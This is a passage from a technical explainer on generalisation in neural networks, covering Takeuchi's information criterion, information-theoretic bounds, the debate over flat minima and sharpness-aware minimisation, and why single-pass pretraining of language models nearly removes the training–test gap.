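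2. **Shift of the minimum.** At a distance d from θ*, the training loss is about its value at θ* plus gd + ½Hd². This is lowest at d = −g/H, where training ends.
3. **Cost on the test side.** Moving a distance g/H from θ* raises the test loss by ½H(g/H)² = g²/(2H). The average of g² is C/N, so the average cost is C/(2HN).
4. **Flattery on the training side.** Putting d = −g/H into step 2 shows that the training loss at its own minimum is g²/(2H) lower than at θ*. The average is again C/(2HN).
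5. **Sum.** At θ* itself the two losses agree on average, because θ* does not depend on which examples landed in the training set. The gap is therefore C/(2HN) + C/(2HN) = C/(HN).

With many parameters, Tr(H⁻¹C) is the sum of C/H over the principal directions of the Hessian. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) splits the gap into the same parts. Training loss underestimates test loss even for a simple, well-behaved model because training fits the parameters to the same examples used to compute that loss (step 4).

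The formula is exact for estimating a mean with the loss ½(θ − x)². The curvature is then 1, and C is the variance of the data, σ². The average test loss is ½σ²(1 + 1/N) and the average training loss is ½σ²(1 − 1/N), so the gap is σ²/N. The first two rows of the opening section's table both have a curvature of 1, but C is 0.67 in the first and 66.7 in the second. With 1,000 examples, their gaps would be 0.00067 and 0.067, a hundredfold difference at the same curvature.

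If the loss is −log p and the model's probabilities match the data, C equals H. Every direction then contributes 1/N, and the gap is the number of parameters divided by N. This is Hirotugu Akaike's 1974 criterion, apart from a scaling factor. The coin model from the previous section has one parameter, so after 1,000 flips its gap is about 0.001, whatever the true probability of heads. When the model does not match the data, the parameter count can give a badly wrong estimate, and the formula needs the actual C and H.

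The table shows two parameters with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, for N = 1,000. The last column gives a substitute for Tr(H⁻¹C) that takes less compute.

| Gradient variance, steep direction | Gradient variance, flat direction | Tr(H⁻¹C) | Gap | Tr(C)/Tr(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.011 | 1.09 |
| 10.9 | 0.1 | 2.09 | 0.00209 | 1.09 |

In the first row, C equals H and the gap is two parameters divided by 1,000. The minimum typically shifts by 0.01 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one, and each shift raises the test loss by 0.0005 on average. In the second row, the flat direction has ten times the variance but the same curvature. The typical shift there grows to 0.32, which raises the test loss by 0.005 on average, and the total gap is 5.5 times as large. The third row adds the same amount of variance to the steep direction instead, which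 makes almost no difference to the gap.

### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the criterion on deep networks. They first trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 images of house numbers. In one set of runs they varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units, and in another they replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The criterion matched the gap more closely than either Akaike's parameter count or sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the input. Akaike's estimate could not track the changing gap in the second set of runs, because randomising labels does not change the number of parameters.

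The broader test used the five kinds of network and three sets of shrunken images described in the previous section. Thomas and colleagues also varied the learning rate (three values), the batch size (64 or 512) and the training set size (5,000 to 50,000 images). Across all these models, the criterion, with H and C computed on test data, tracked the gap closely. The trace of the Hessian, also computed on test data, tracked it much less well.

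Inverting H is difficult in practice because most of a network's curvatures are close to zero, and dividing by them gives huge, unstable numbers. Thomas and colleagues dropped every direction with a curvature below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cut-off sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and a higher one made them far too small, because the formula gives the flattest directions the most weight. For some losses the criterion does not exist. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) gives the example of the Laplace distribution, whose loss is the absolute error. The graph of this loss consists of straight lines, so the Hessian is zero.

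Thomas and colleagues propose two cheaper versions:

- **Tr(F⁻¹C)** replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which is easier to compute. It predicted the gap almost as well.
- **Tr(C)/Tr(F)** needs no inversion. It worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones.

They justify using the ratio of traces by the close alignment of C and F. If C is α times F, the ratio is α, and Tr(F⁻¹C) is α times the number of directions kept. The two then rank models in the same order as long as that number stays about the same across models. The ratio can still mislead, as in the second and third rows of the table above, which have the same ratio but very different gaps. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) objects that with only a few classes, the many small eigenvalues dominate both traces. The ratio then measures only the overall size of those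 eigenvalues, not how well the network separates the classes.

A larger limitation is that all these tests used test data to compute the matrices. Anyone who has test data can get the gap directly by subtracting the training loss from the test loss. Computing the matrices from training data fails for networks that have fitted every training example, where a prediction would be most useful. C is close to zero for these networks, so the predicted gap is too, even if the network has memorised random labels. The experiments are therefore good evidence that noise and curvature together explain the gap in small networks, but they do not provide a way to predict it from training data.

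### Larger networks

In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues trained over 5,000 models, the largest with about 134 million parameters. Calculating the criterion exactly would need over 200 terabytes of memory even for a small eight-layer ResNet, so they used approximations such as the ratio of traces for the larger networks. They estimated the matrices from validation data. The table gives rank correlations between the ratio of traces and the gap, among runs that differ only in settings such as learning rate and momentum.

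| Network and data | Parameters per training example | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Three layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The low-compute approximation partly explains the poor results on small networks. With the full matrices, the correlation was 0.53 for the two-layer network, which follows one of Thomas and colleagues' designs, but −0.62 for the three-layer network. Thomas and colleagues had earlier succeeded at a different task, comparing models across datasets, training-set sizes and architectures, which have very different gaps. Ranking runs of one network on one dataset is harder, and it is closer to what someone tuning a network needs.

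Naganuma and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training ends close to it. Ordinary networks violate this, for example because swapping two hidden units gives different parameters with the same outputs. But when a network is extremely wide, its parameters barely move during training, and its output is nearly a linear function of them. In this "neural tangent kernel" regime, the loss behaves like a single smooth bowl and the derivation holds. Outside this regime, as networks learn new internal features, the derivation is no longer justified.

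The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Naganuma and colleagues used the number of parameters per example as a stand-in for closeness to the linear regime and did not measure how linear the networks were. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which most image classifiers use. They mention a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues that covers more than 40 measures and 10,000 configurations. In that benchmark, information criteria often had negligible predictive power when the test and training data came from the same source, but could be highly predictive when the sources differed.

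Naganuma and colleagues also tried using the criterion to stop unpromising runs early. In a single search with a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, it kept the run that ended up best, while stopping by validation loss kept the third best.

### Why flat directions can enlarge the gap

Dividing by H seems to contradict the view that flat solutions generalise better. If the noise stays the same and a valley becomes ten times flatter, its minimum shifts ten times as far between training sets. The squared shift is a hundred times as large and the curvature is a tenth as large, so the gap grows tenfold.

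The opening section's argument for flatness used a fixed shift of half a unit, but the shift would differ between its examples. The valley with a curvature of 4 has the same C as the valley with a curvature of 1, so with equal amounts of data the steeper valley's minimum would move a quarter as far, and its gap would be a quarter as large.

Flatness can still help if the noise variance shrinks faster than the curvature. Suppose the noise variance in a direction with curvature h is a·h^γ, for some constant a. That direction then adds a·h^(γ−1)/N to the gap. At γ = 1 the gap does not depend on curvature and equals a times the number of directions, divided by N. At γ = 2 the gap is a·Tr(H)/N, so flatter solutions have a smaller gap. The table takes a = 1 and N = 1,000 and compares the two-parameter example with a solution that is ten times flatter in both directions.

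| γ | Gap with curvatures 10 and 0.1 | Gap with curvatures 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise unrelated to curvature) | 0.0101 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.0101 | 0.00101 |

This is an inference from Takeuchi's formula, not an experimental result. Zhang, Yang and Tu measured exponents near 1 with squared loss and as high as 1.5 with cross-entropy, which suggests that flatness should matter little with squared loss and help somewhat with cross-entropy. But they measured those exponents across directions within one layer of one network, using training data. Comparing two solutions also requires the factor a to be the same in both, which may not be true. With squared loss, a is roughly twice the loss, so if two solutions were equally flat, the one with larger errors would have the larger gap.

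### The shift between training and test minima

Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, look only at the test side of the gap. Let s be the shift from a minimum of the training loss to the nearest minimum of the test loss, and H the Hessian of the test loss. The test loss at the training minimum is then about

(lowest test loss nearby) + ½sᵀHs.

Bradley and colleagues call the second term the shift-curvature. Averaged over random training sets, it equals the test-side half of Takeuchi's gap. But they take the shift as given, so it can also come from a change in the data, such as when the test set is collected years after the training set. Takeuchi's derivation does not cover that case.

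The term also avoids a well-known objection to flatness, which is that rescaling the parameters changes the curvature without changing what the network does. Measuring a parameter in units ten times as large multiplies the curvature H by 100 but divides the shift s by 10, so ½Hs² stays the same. It also multiplies C by 100, so Takeuchi's ratio doesn't change either.

Bradley and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10 with two networks without batch normalisation, VGG16 and a ResNet-10. They trained each with SGD at a range of temperatures. From each solution, they continued training at a very low temperature to reach a minimum of the training loss, and separately trained on the test images to reach a nearby minimum of the test loss. They then measured both losses along the straight line between these two minima and fitted a parabola to each.

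Higher temperatures led to solutions with lower curvature along this line, a smaller shift-curvature and a lower test loss, even though the training loss at the minimum was higher. The shift-curvature made up more of the test loss than the lowest test loss nearby did. The formula predicted the measured test loss well, but the parabola came from the same line as the measurement, so the agreement mostly shows that the valley is roughly parabolic there.

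The direction of the shift cannot be determined from a training run, so Bradley and colleagues conclude that reducing curvature in every direction is useful. This helps only if the shift does not grow too much as curvature falls. In their experiments, the shift grew with temperature for VGG16 and shrank for ResNet-10, and curvature fell enough in both cases to reduce the product. *The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022) also splits the gap in each direction into sharpness and the size of a weight change. It finds that regularisation, the amount of training data and wrong labels can each change one factor or both.

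Bradley and colleagues also built a one-parameter loss with two valleys, one deep and narrow, the other shallower and wide. At a temperature of zero, the model settles in the deep valley. A higher temperature makes the wide valley more likely, so the average training loss rises and the average test loss falls, until the noise is large enough to raise both. If the deeper valley is also the wider one, any noise raises both losses.

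### The gap as dependence on the training set

Both accounts so far rely on a parabolic approximation near a minimum. Gomez-Uribe (2022), in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, derives an exact expression for the average gap without this approximation. When the training and test data come from the same distribution, the average gap is minus the sum, over all parameter values, of the covariance between the probability that training ends at that value and the training loss there. Each covariance is taken across random training sets. The gap is positive if training tends to end at values where the loss happens to be low on the particular training set.

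Gomez-Uribe also trained a ResNet with 2.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, reshuffling all 60,000 images into new training and test sets for each random seed. The gap depended on learning rate and batch size almost entirely through the temperature T, and over a wide range of temperatures it followed a/T + b, with fitted constants a and b. Training loss rose with temperature throughout, but in this range it was about a hundredth of the test loss, so the test loss nearly equalled the gap and fell with it. At still higher temperatures the test loss rose again, although the gap fell a second time. The gap can therefore be small when the test loss is high, if the training loss is also high.

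Information-theoretic bounds measure the same dependence on the training set with one number, the mutual information I between the training set and the final weights. It says how much someone who saw the weights would learn about which examples the network trained on. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that

average gap ≤ √(2R²I/N),

where R limits how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is at most ½. If the weights carry 1,000 nats of information (about 1,440 bits) about 50,000 training examples, the gap is at most √(2 × 0.25 × 1,000/50,000) = 0.1.

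For SGD the mutual information can be infinite, in which case the bound places no limit on the gap. In 2021, Neu and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing an imaginary copy of the run with random noise added at every step. The noise reduces the mutual information, but the proof must also account for the change in loss that the noise causes, which is small at a flat minimum. Their bound therefore has one term for gradient variance along the run and one for flatness.

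Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller batches reduced the measured gap but raised Wang and Mao's tighter version of this bound. Its variance term increases with the extra gradient noise from smaller batches but doesn't account for the flatter solutions they lead to.

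Their remedy is to let the imaginary change to the weights depend on everything in the run, including the training data and the final weights. The change can then be large in flat directions, where it barely affects the loss, and small in sharp ones. The resulting bound is small when the solution is flat and independently trained models differ mostly along flat directions.

Takeuchi's derivation leads to a similar condition, at least for differences that come from the training data. Across random training sets, the variance of the trained parameter in a given direction is C/(H²N). Multiplying this by the curvature H gives that direction's share of the gap, C/(HN). In the first row of the two-parameter table, the trained values have variances of 0.0001 and 0.01. Multiplying these by the curvatures, 10 and 0.1, gives 0.001 for each parameter's share of the gap. The second parameter has a hundred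 times the variance but adds the same amount because the loss is a hundred times flatter in its direction.

For each setting, Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 models on different parts of CIFAR-10. Their bound followed the measured gap as they varied the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay, and it exceeded the gap by only a few per cent. Earlier bounds were much looser, and some did not reflect the benefit of stronger weight decay.

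Most of that tightness comes from the penalty for changing the weights, not from the information-theoretic part. In the experiments, the product of the information and flatness terms was close to zero, so the penalty made up almost the whole bound. The penalty depends heavily on the gradient of the loss over all possible data, which Peng and colleagues estimated from validation images and regard as the main limitation of their bound. This reliance on held-out data may be hard to avoid. Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gastpar and colleagues that, for models with more parameters than they need, no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

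## Whether flatness alone predicts generalisation

Takeuchi's formula uses both gradient noise and curvature. According to the better-known flat-minima hypothesis, which leaves out the noise, a network generalises better if training ends at a flat minimum. Researchers have argued about the hypothesis for almost thirty years, partly because they measure flatness in different ways.

### The description-length argument

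In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter values in which the error stays about the same. They expected flat minima to generalise well because they take fewer bits to describe, and simpler models tend to overfit less.

Suppose someone has to send a colleague a weight between −8 and 8. They can halve the interval, write 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeat until the interval fits inside the range of values that work equally well. This takes about 4 bits if the weight can be off by 0.5 in either direction, and about 8 if it can be off by only 1/32. A parameter with curvature H can move about √(2ε/H) before the loss rises by ε, so multiplying the curvature by 100 shrinks the range to a tenth and adds about 3.3 bits per parameter.

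A network that has memorised random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images must contain at least 166,000 bits about those labels, since each label is one of ten classes and carries about 3.3 bits. A network that can be described in fewer bits can't have memorised them.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm that penalises the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points, and no classifier could get the error below 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained for flatness had errors 0 to 0.25 points above it. The algorithm also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the result supports simplicity as an explanation at least as much as flatness.

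They also tried to predict the German stock market from 24 training examples. The flat networks usually made more correct predictions than networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but often had a higher squared error because their few mistakes were confident.

The idea became popular again when Keskar and colleagues linked large batches to sharp minima and worse test accuracy. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution.

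### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of flatness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10. If every weight in one layer is multiplied by 10 and every weight in the next is divided by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input.

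The smallest example is the network b·relu(a·x) trained on one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, with the loss ½(output − y)². At a perfect fit, the curvature is b² along a and a² along b.

| | a | b | Output at x = 1 | Curvature along a | Curvature along b | tr(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

The two networks produce the same output for every input, so they have the same test loss, but the second is 50 times as sharp. In larger ReLU networks, rescaling layers can also change the sharpness without changing the outputs. The part of H for the enlarged layer shrinks by a factor of 100, and the part for the shrunken layer grows by the same factor. Every good solution can therefore be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function.

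Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in a different way. Each minimum connects to infinitely many rescaled copies of itself, so its region has infinite volume and all minima count as equally flat. Keskar and colleagues' measure fails too, because shrinking one layer far enough puts its weights within a small step of zero, where the network's output is constant. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar failure for a variant of this measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

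This proves that curvature alone can't determine how well a network generalises, but it doesn't prove that training ever reaches the sharp rescaled networks. At a learning rate η of 0.1, the stability limit on curvature is 2/η = 20, so full-batch gradient descent could settle at the original network in the table but not at the rescaled one. Flatness could therefore still be a useful predictor among the networks that a single algorithm produces.

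### Scale-adjusted sharpness

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. Petzka and colleagues proposed one such measure, relative flatness, in 2021. For a layer with rows of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_st),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t, ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the product of the two rows, and H_st is the part of the Hessian that belongs to them. Despite its name, a low value means a flat solution.

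For a single weight the formula is w²H. In the table above, a²H equals 1 for both the original network (1 × 1) and the rescaled one (100 × 0.01), and the same holds for b. This measures how much the loss rises when a weight changes by a given percentage instead of a given amount. The Fisher–Rao norm, another common choice, multiplies parameters by their gradients, so the scale cancels in the same way.

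Relative flatness is measured at one chosen layer, usually the last. The theory linking it to generalisation assumes that small changes in the layer's inputs don't change the correct label, and that the training examples, as the network encodes them, are representative of the data. So a flat solution may not generalise if the training data is unrepresentative.

### Comparisons across thousands of networks

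In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped every run at the same training loss, so differences in training loss could not explain differences in generalisation. Then they checked whether each of 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between test and training error.

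A plain rank correlation can be misleading. A measure that captured only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362, because depth affects the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this test. Sharpness-based measures did best overall, including Keskar and colleagues' measure and some based on how much random noise the weights tolerate. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some were negatively correlated with the gap.

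Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should not fail completely in some settings, even if it does well in others. They tested 24 measures on over 1,600,000 pairs of training runs on the same two datasets, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. They checked whether each measure identified the network with the larger generalisation gap in each pair, and judged the measure by its worst setting.

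Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation every time for at least one kind of change, so none did better than a coin flip in its worst case. Most measures worked when training set size changed, but none worked reliably when network width and depth changed. A few of the noise-tolerance measures worked across a large share of the settings.

This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, since a measure can be the best on average and still fail in some cases. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example. For a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, a valid bound on the test error depends on the length of the weight vector, but the length has no effect on which label the classifier predicts. The bound works because this training method gives short weight vectors when the classes are well separated. Changing the length afterwards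 changes the bound but not the error. Flatness may be a similar by-product of training.

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to newer networks in 2023. They found no strong correlation between sharpness and test accuracy across a range of modern architectures and settings, according to *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023). Wen, Li and Ma attribute this mainly to sharp networks that generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also cites experiments in which flatter solutions tended to generalise worse.

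### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness causes good generalisation, then an algorithm that seeks flat solutions should improve test performance. The best-known algorithm of this kind is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021. Each step works like this:

1. Compute the batch gradient g at the current parameters θ.
2. Move uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. This is roughly the worst point within that distance.
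3. Compute the gradient of the same batch at that point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step using the new gradient.

SAM needs two gradient calculations per step. An example with two valleys, of curvature 1 and 100, shows why it avoids sharp ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent would converge in both. SAM with ρ = 0.1 always uses a gradient from 0.1 further up the slope, so it overshoots the minimum and ends up bouncing from side to side. In the flat valley it bounces 0.0005 either side of the minimum, which hardly affects the loss. In the steep valley it bounces 0.1 either side, which raises the loss by 0.5. As at the edge of stability, that extra loss pushes the parameters towards flatter regions.

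SAM improves test accuracy on many image tasks. Wen and colleagues asked whether flatness was the reason. In the problem they used, each input is a list of 30 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The training set had 100 examples. They analysed four kinds of two-layer ReLU network, proved what the flattest perfect fits to the training data look like, and trained each kind with SAM. The bias in the table is a constant that the network adds to a hidden unit's input.

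| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation needs an extra condition on the training set, though SAM did well without it.

Biases matter because they let a hidden unit respond to a single training example. A network with 100 hidden units can use one for each training example and output zero for every other input. It fits the training set perfectly but gets the other billion or so possible inputs wrong. Another network uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and gets every input right. With squared loss and a perfect fit, tr(H) is twice the average squared gradient of the network's output. Wen and colleagues' formula gives 22.3 as the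 lowest possible tr(H) here. Both networks reach this minimum, so flatness gives no reason to prefer the one that generalises.

When Wen and colleagues trained the network with bias terms, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse. Its test performance was declining after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, but SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than SAM's preference for flat solutions must help it there, and they don't know what it is.

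### The 2026 results on homogeneous networks

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, examine the rescaling objection more carefully. Rescaling can make any solution sharper, but it can only make one flatter up to a limit. In the small ReLU example, tr(H) is a² + b² and a perfect fit needs ab = 1, so no rescaling can reduce tr(H) below 2. Each function therefore has a flattest version, and it makes sense to compare functions by these versions.

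They study two-layer networks with homogeneous activations, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k^c. For ReLU, c is 1. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, and the number of training examples, n, is roughly equal to the input dimension. They identify a class of perfect fits that generalise badly because their first-layer weights point in the wrong directions. Even after the best rescaling, these are sharper than the flattest perfect fit by a factor of about n^(c/(c+1)). For ReLU and 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that the flattest perfect fits all generalise if the labels have little noise and the network can represent the true function closely enough.

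Vardhan and colleagues say this doesn't conflict with the memorising networks that Wen and colleagues found, because those require every training input to be a corner of the shape the inputs span, which they consider unlikely for Gaussian inputs. They add that their results extend to networks with biases.

The result seems doubtful for networks with biases. In high dimensions, a hyperplane can separate nearly any Gaussian point from the rest of the sample. With 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, a point's inner product with itself is about 1,000, and its inner product with any other point is rarely much above 100. A hidden unit with a bias can therefore still pick out a single example, and Wen and colleagues' construction appears to work unchanged. The result is better supported for networks without biases, where both groups find that the flattest solutions generalise.

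### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested the hypothesis on ordinary image classifiers using scale-adjusted measures. They trained each network with and without weight decay, random image augmentation and SAM. Each comparison used ten pairs of runs, with the same starting weights and data order within each pair. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where higher values of relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm mean a sharper solution. The training accuracy is their test accuracy plus their accuracy gap.

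| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The worst network was the flattest and the best was the sharpest. SAM itself led to sharper solutions by both measures. The best networks were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Results on CIFAR-100 and with other architectures were broadly similar. But on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone gave higher accuracy and a slightly flatter solution by the Fisher–Rao norm.

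Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two circles of points, one inside the other. As they moved the circles closer together, the solutions became sharper, even though every network classified every test point correctly. Randomising the labels also made solutions sharper, but those networks did worse on test points. A sharp solution can therefore mean that a network has memorised noise or that it has correctly learned a tight boundary.

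A flatter solution can generalise worse if it was trained on less data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on 1%, 10% and all of the MNIST digits, using the training loss on the 1% subset for all three. It measures flatness as the volume around each solution, estimated by moving the parameters in 500 random directions until the loss exceeds 0.1. All three networks have a low loss on the small subset, but the one trained only on that subset has by far the largest volume and the worst test accuracy. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.

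*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* proposes that the better solutions also exist on the small dataset, but take up so little volume that training is very unlikely to find them. Extra data shrinks the volume of nearly all solutions, but it shrinks the volume of bad ones faster.

### The case that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue instead, in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, that flatness is necessary for generalisation. They first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only generalises much later. They trained a small transformer for a million steps on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Their relative flatness measure, on which lower values mean flatter, stayed high while the network was memorising and dropped sharply at about the time validation accuracy rose.

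They then tested for cause and effect by rewarding sharpness during training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way throughout reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% with normal training. A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached 38%, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, and the relative flatness measure on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

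These results show that pushing a network towards sharp solutions can substantially reduce its accuracy. They are weaker evidence that flatness is necessary, since 60% accuracy is far above the 10% that guessing would give. Han and colleagues note that the reward for sharpness conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, because it works only while the network is uncertain about its predictions. That conflict may explain the lost accuracy. They report that rewarding flatness does not improve generalisation much, and suggest using relative flatness to diagnose networks instead of optimising it.

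Another problem is that Han and colleagues rewarded an approximation that is an upper bound on relative flatness, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights in a classifier's last layer doesn't change its predictions, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. This doesn't change the exact measure either, but it can make the approximation arbitrarily large. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore receive different updates from the same reward.

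Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row of weights before calculating the measure. In long CIFAR-10 runs, he still found that rewarding sharpness held back generalisation substantially and reversibly. The evidence for delayed generalisation after memorisation, as in grokking, was less consistent.

### Confidence and the choice of comparison

Most of these disagreements involve cross-entropy, where scale-adjusted measures have a weakness unrelated to rescaling layers. Take a two-class model with one weight w and one training example with input 1. If the model gives the correct class probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p) and relative flatness is w²p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, w is 2.2 and the measure is 0.43. If w grows until p is 0.999, the measure falls to 0.05. The model is then nine times flatter by this measure, although it makes the same decision for every input. Han and colleagues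 prove a similar result for full classifiers: when the last layer's inputs cluster perfectly by class, scaling up the weights shrinks the measure towards zero.

An unregularised network may therefore have low sharpness mostly because it is extremely confident about its training examples. This probably explains much of the table above. Augmentation kept the ResNet-18 from fitting every training image, so its training loss was presumably higher and its predictions less extreme, which is consistent with its much better calibration. The table is still a reason to be wary of ranking networks by relative flatness, but it compares networks at different training losses, a comparison Jiang and colleagues took care to avoid.

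The choice of measure can reverse the result for a single phenomenon. In Han and colleagues' grokking runs, the network moves from a sharp solution to a flat one as it starts to generalise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, which also covers modular arithmetic, reports a steady move from flat to sharp. Han and colleagues measured curvature in the last layer, scaled by the size of its weights, while the other study measured how far all the parameters could move before the loss crossed a fixed threshold. Both results can be correct, but neither supports the general claim that networks become flatter when they generalise.

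The studies agree much more closely when they fix the dataset, the measure and the kind of training, and vary only something like the batch size. Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness was among the best predictors when all networks had the same training loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that, on a fixed dataset, batch sizes that led to minima with larger volumes also gave higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, flatter solutions had smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. The correlation reversed when researchers changed the amount of training data or added augmentation, both of which change the function the network has to fit.

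When the data, architecture and flatness measure are fixed, flatter solutions tend to generalise better among those that training usually finds, but this can fail for an algorithm that pursues flatness directly. For example, in Wen and colleagues' network with biases, SAM reached a flatter solution that did worse on new inputs.

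## Single-pass training and the pretraining loss of language models

In most of the experiments so far, the network was trained on each example dozens or hundreds of times. During pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, developers often have so much text that the model is trained on each passage only once. The loss on each new batch is then an estimate of test loss, which removes most of the reasons for distrusting training loss. It is less clear whether gradient noise still helps in this setting, or whether a model that predicts text slightly better is also better at answering questions, doing arithmetic or learning a new task.

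### Why the generalisation gap nearly vanishes

Before SGD uses a batch, the parameters depend only on earlier batches. If the new batch is a fresh random sample from the same source as the test data, the expected loss on it before the update therefore equals the test loss. This stops being true from the second epoch, because the network has already trained on the same examples.

In the earlier problem of estimating an average from ten numbers of variance 1, the expected loss is 0.55 on a new number and 0.45 on the ten numbers already used. The losses on a single-pass training curve are like the 0.55, because each is computed on new data. In the later epochs of a repeated-pass curve, the data have been used before, so the losses are more like the 0.45.

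The gap is therefore zero on average if the loss is recorded during training, but not if it is measured afterwards on text the model has already trained on. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured it afterwards for language models with a billion parameters, scoring each finished model on its own training text and on held-out text. Even a single pass left some memory of the training text, and the gap shrank steadily as they raised the weight decay.

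Single-pass curves have smaller flaws too. If a passage appears several times in the training text, the model has already trained on it when it reaches the later copies. People also usually smooth the curve by averaging over recent steps, which mixes in the losses of older and worse parameters.

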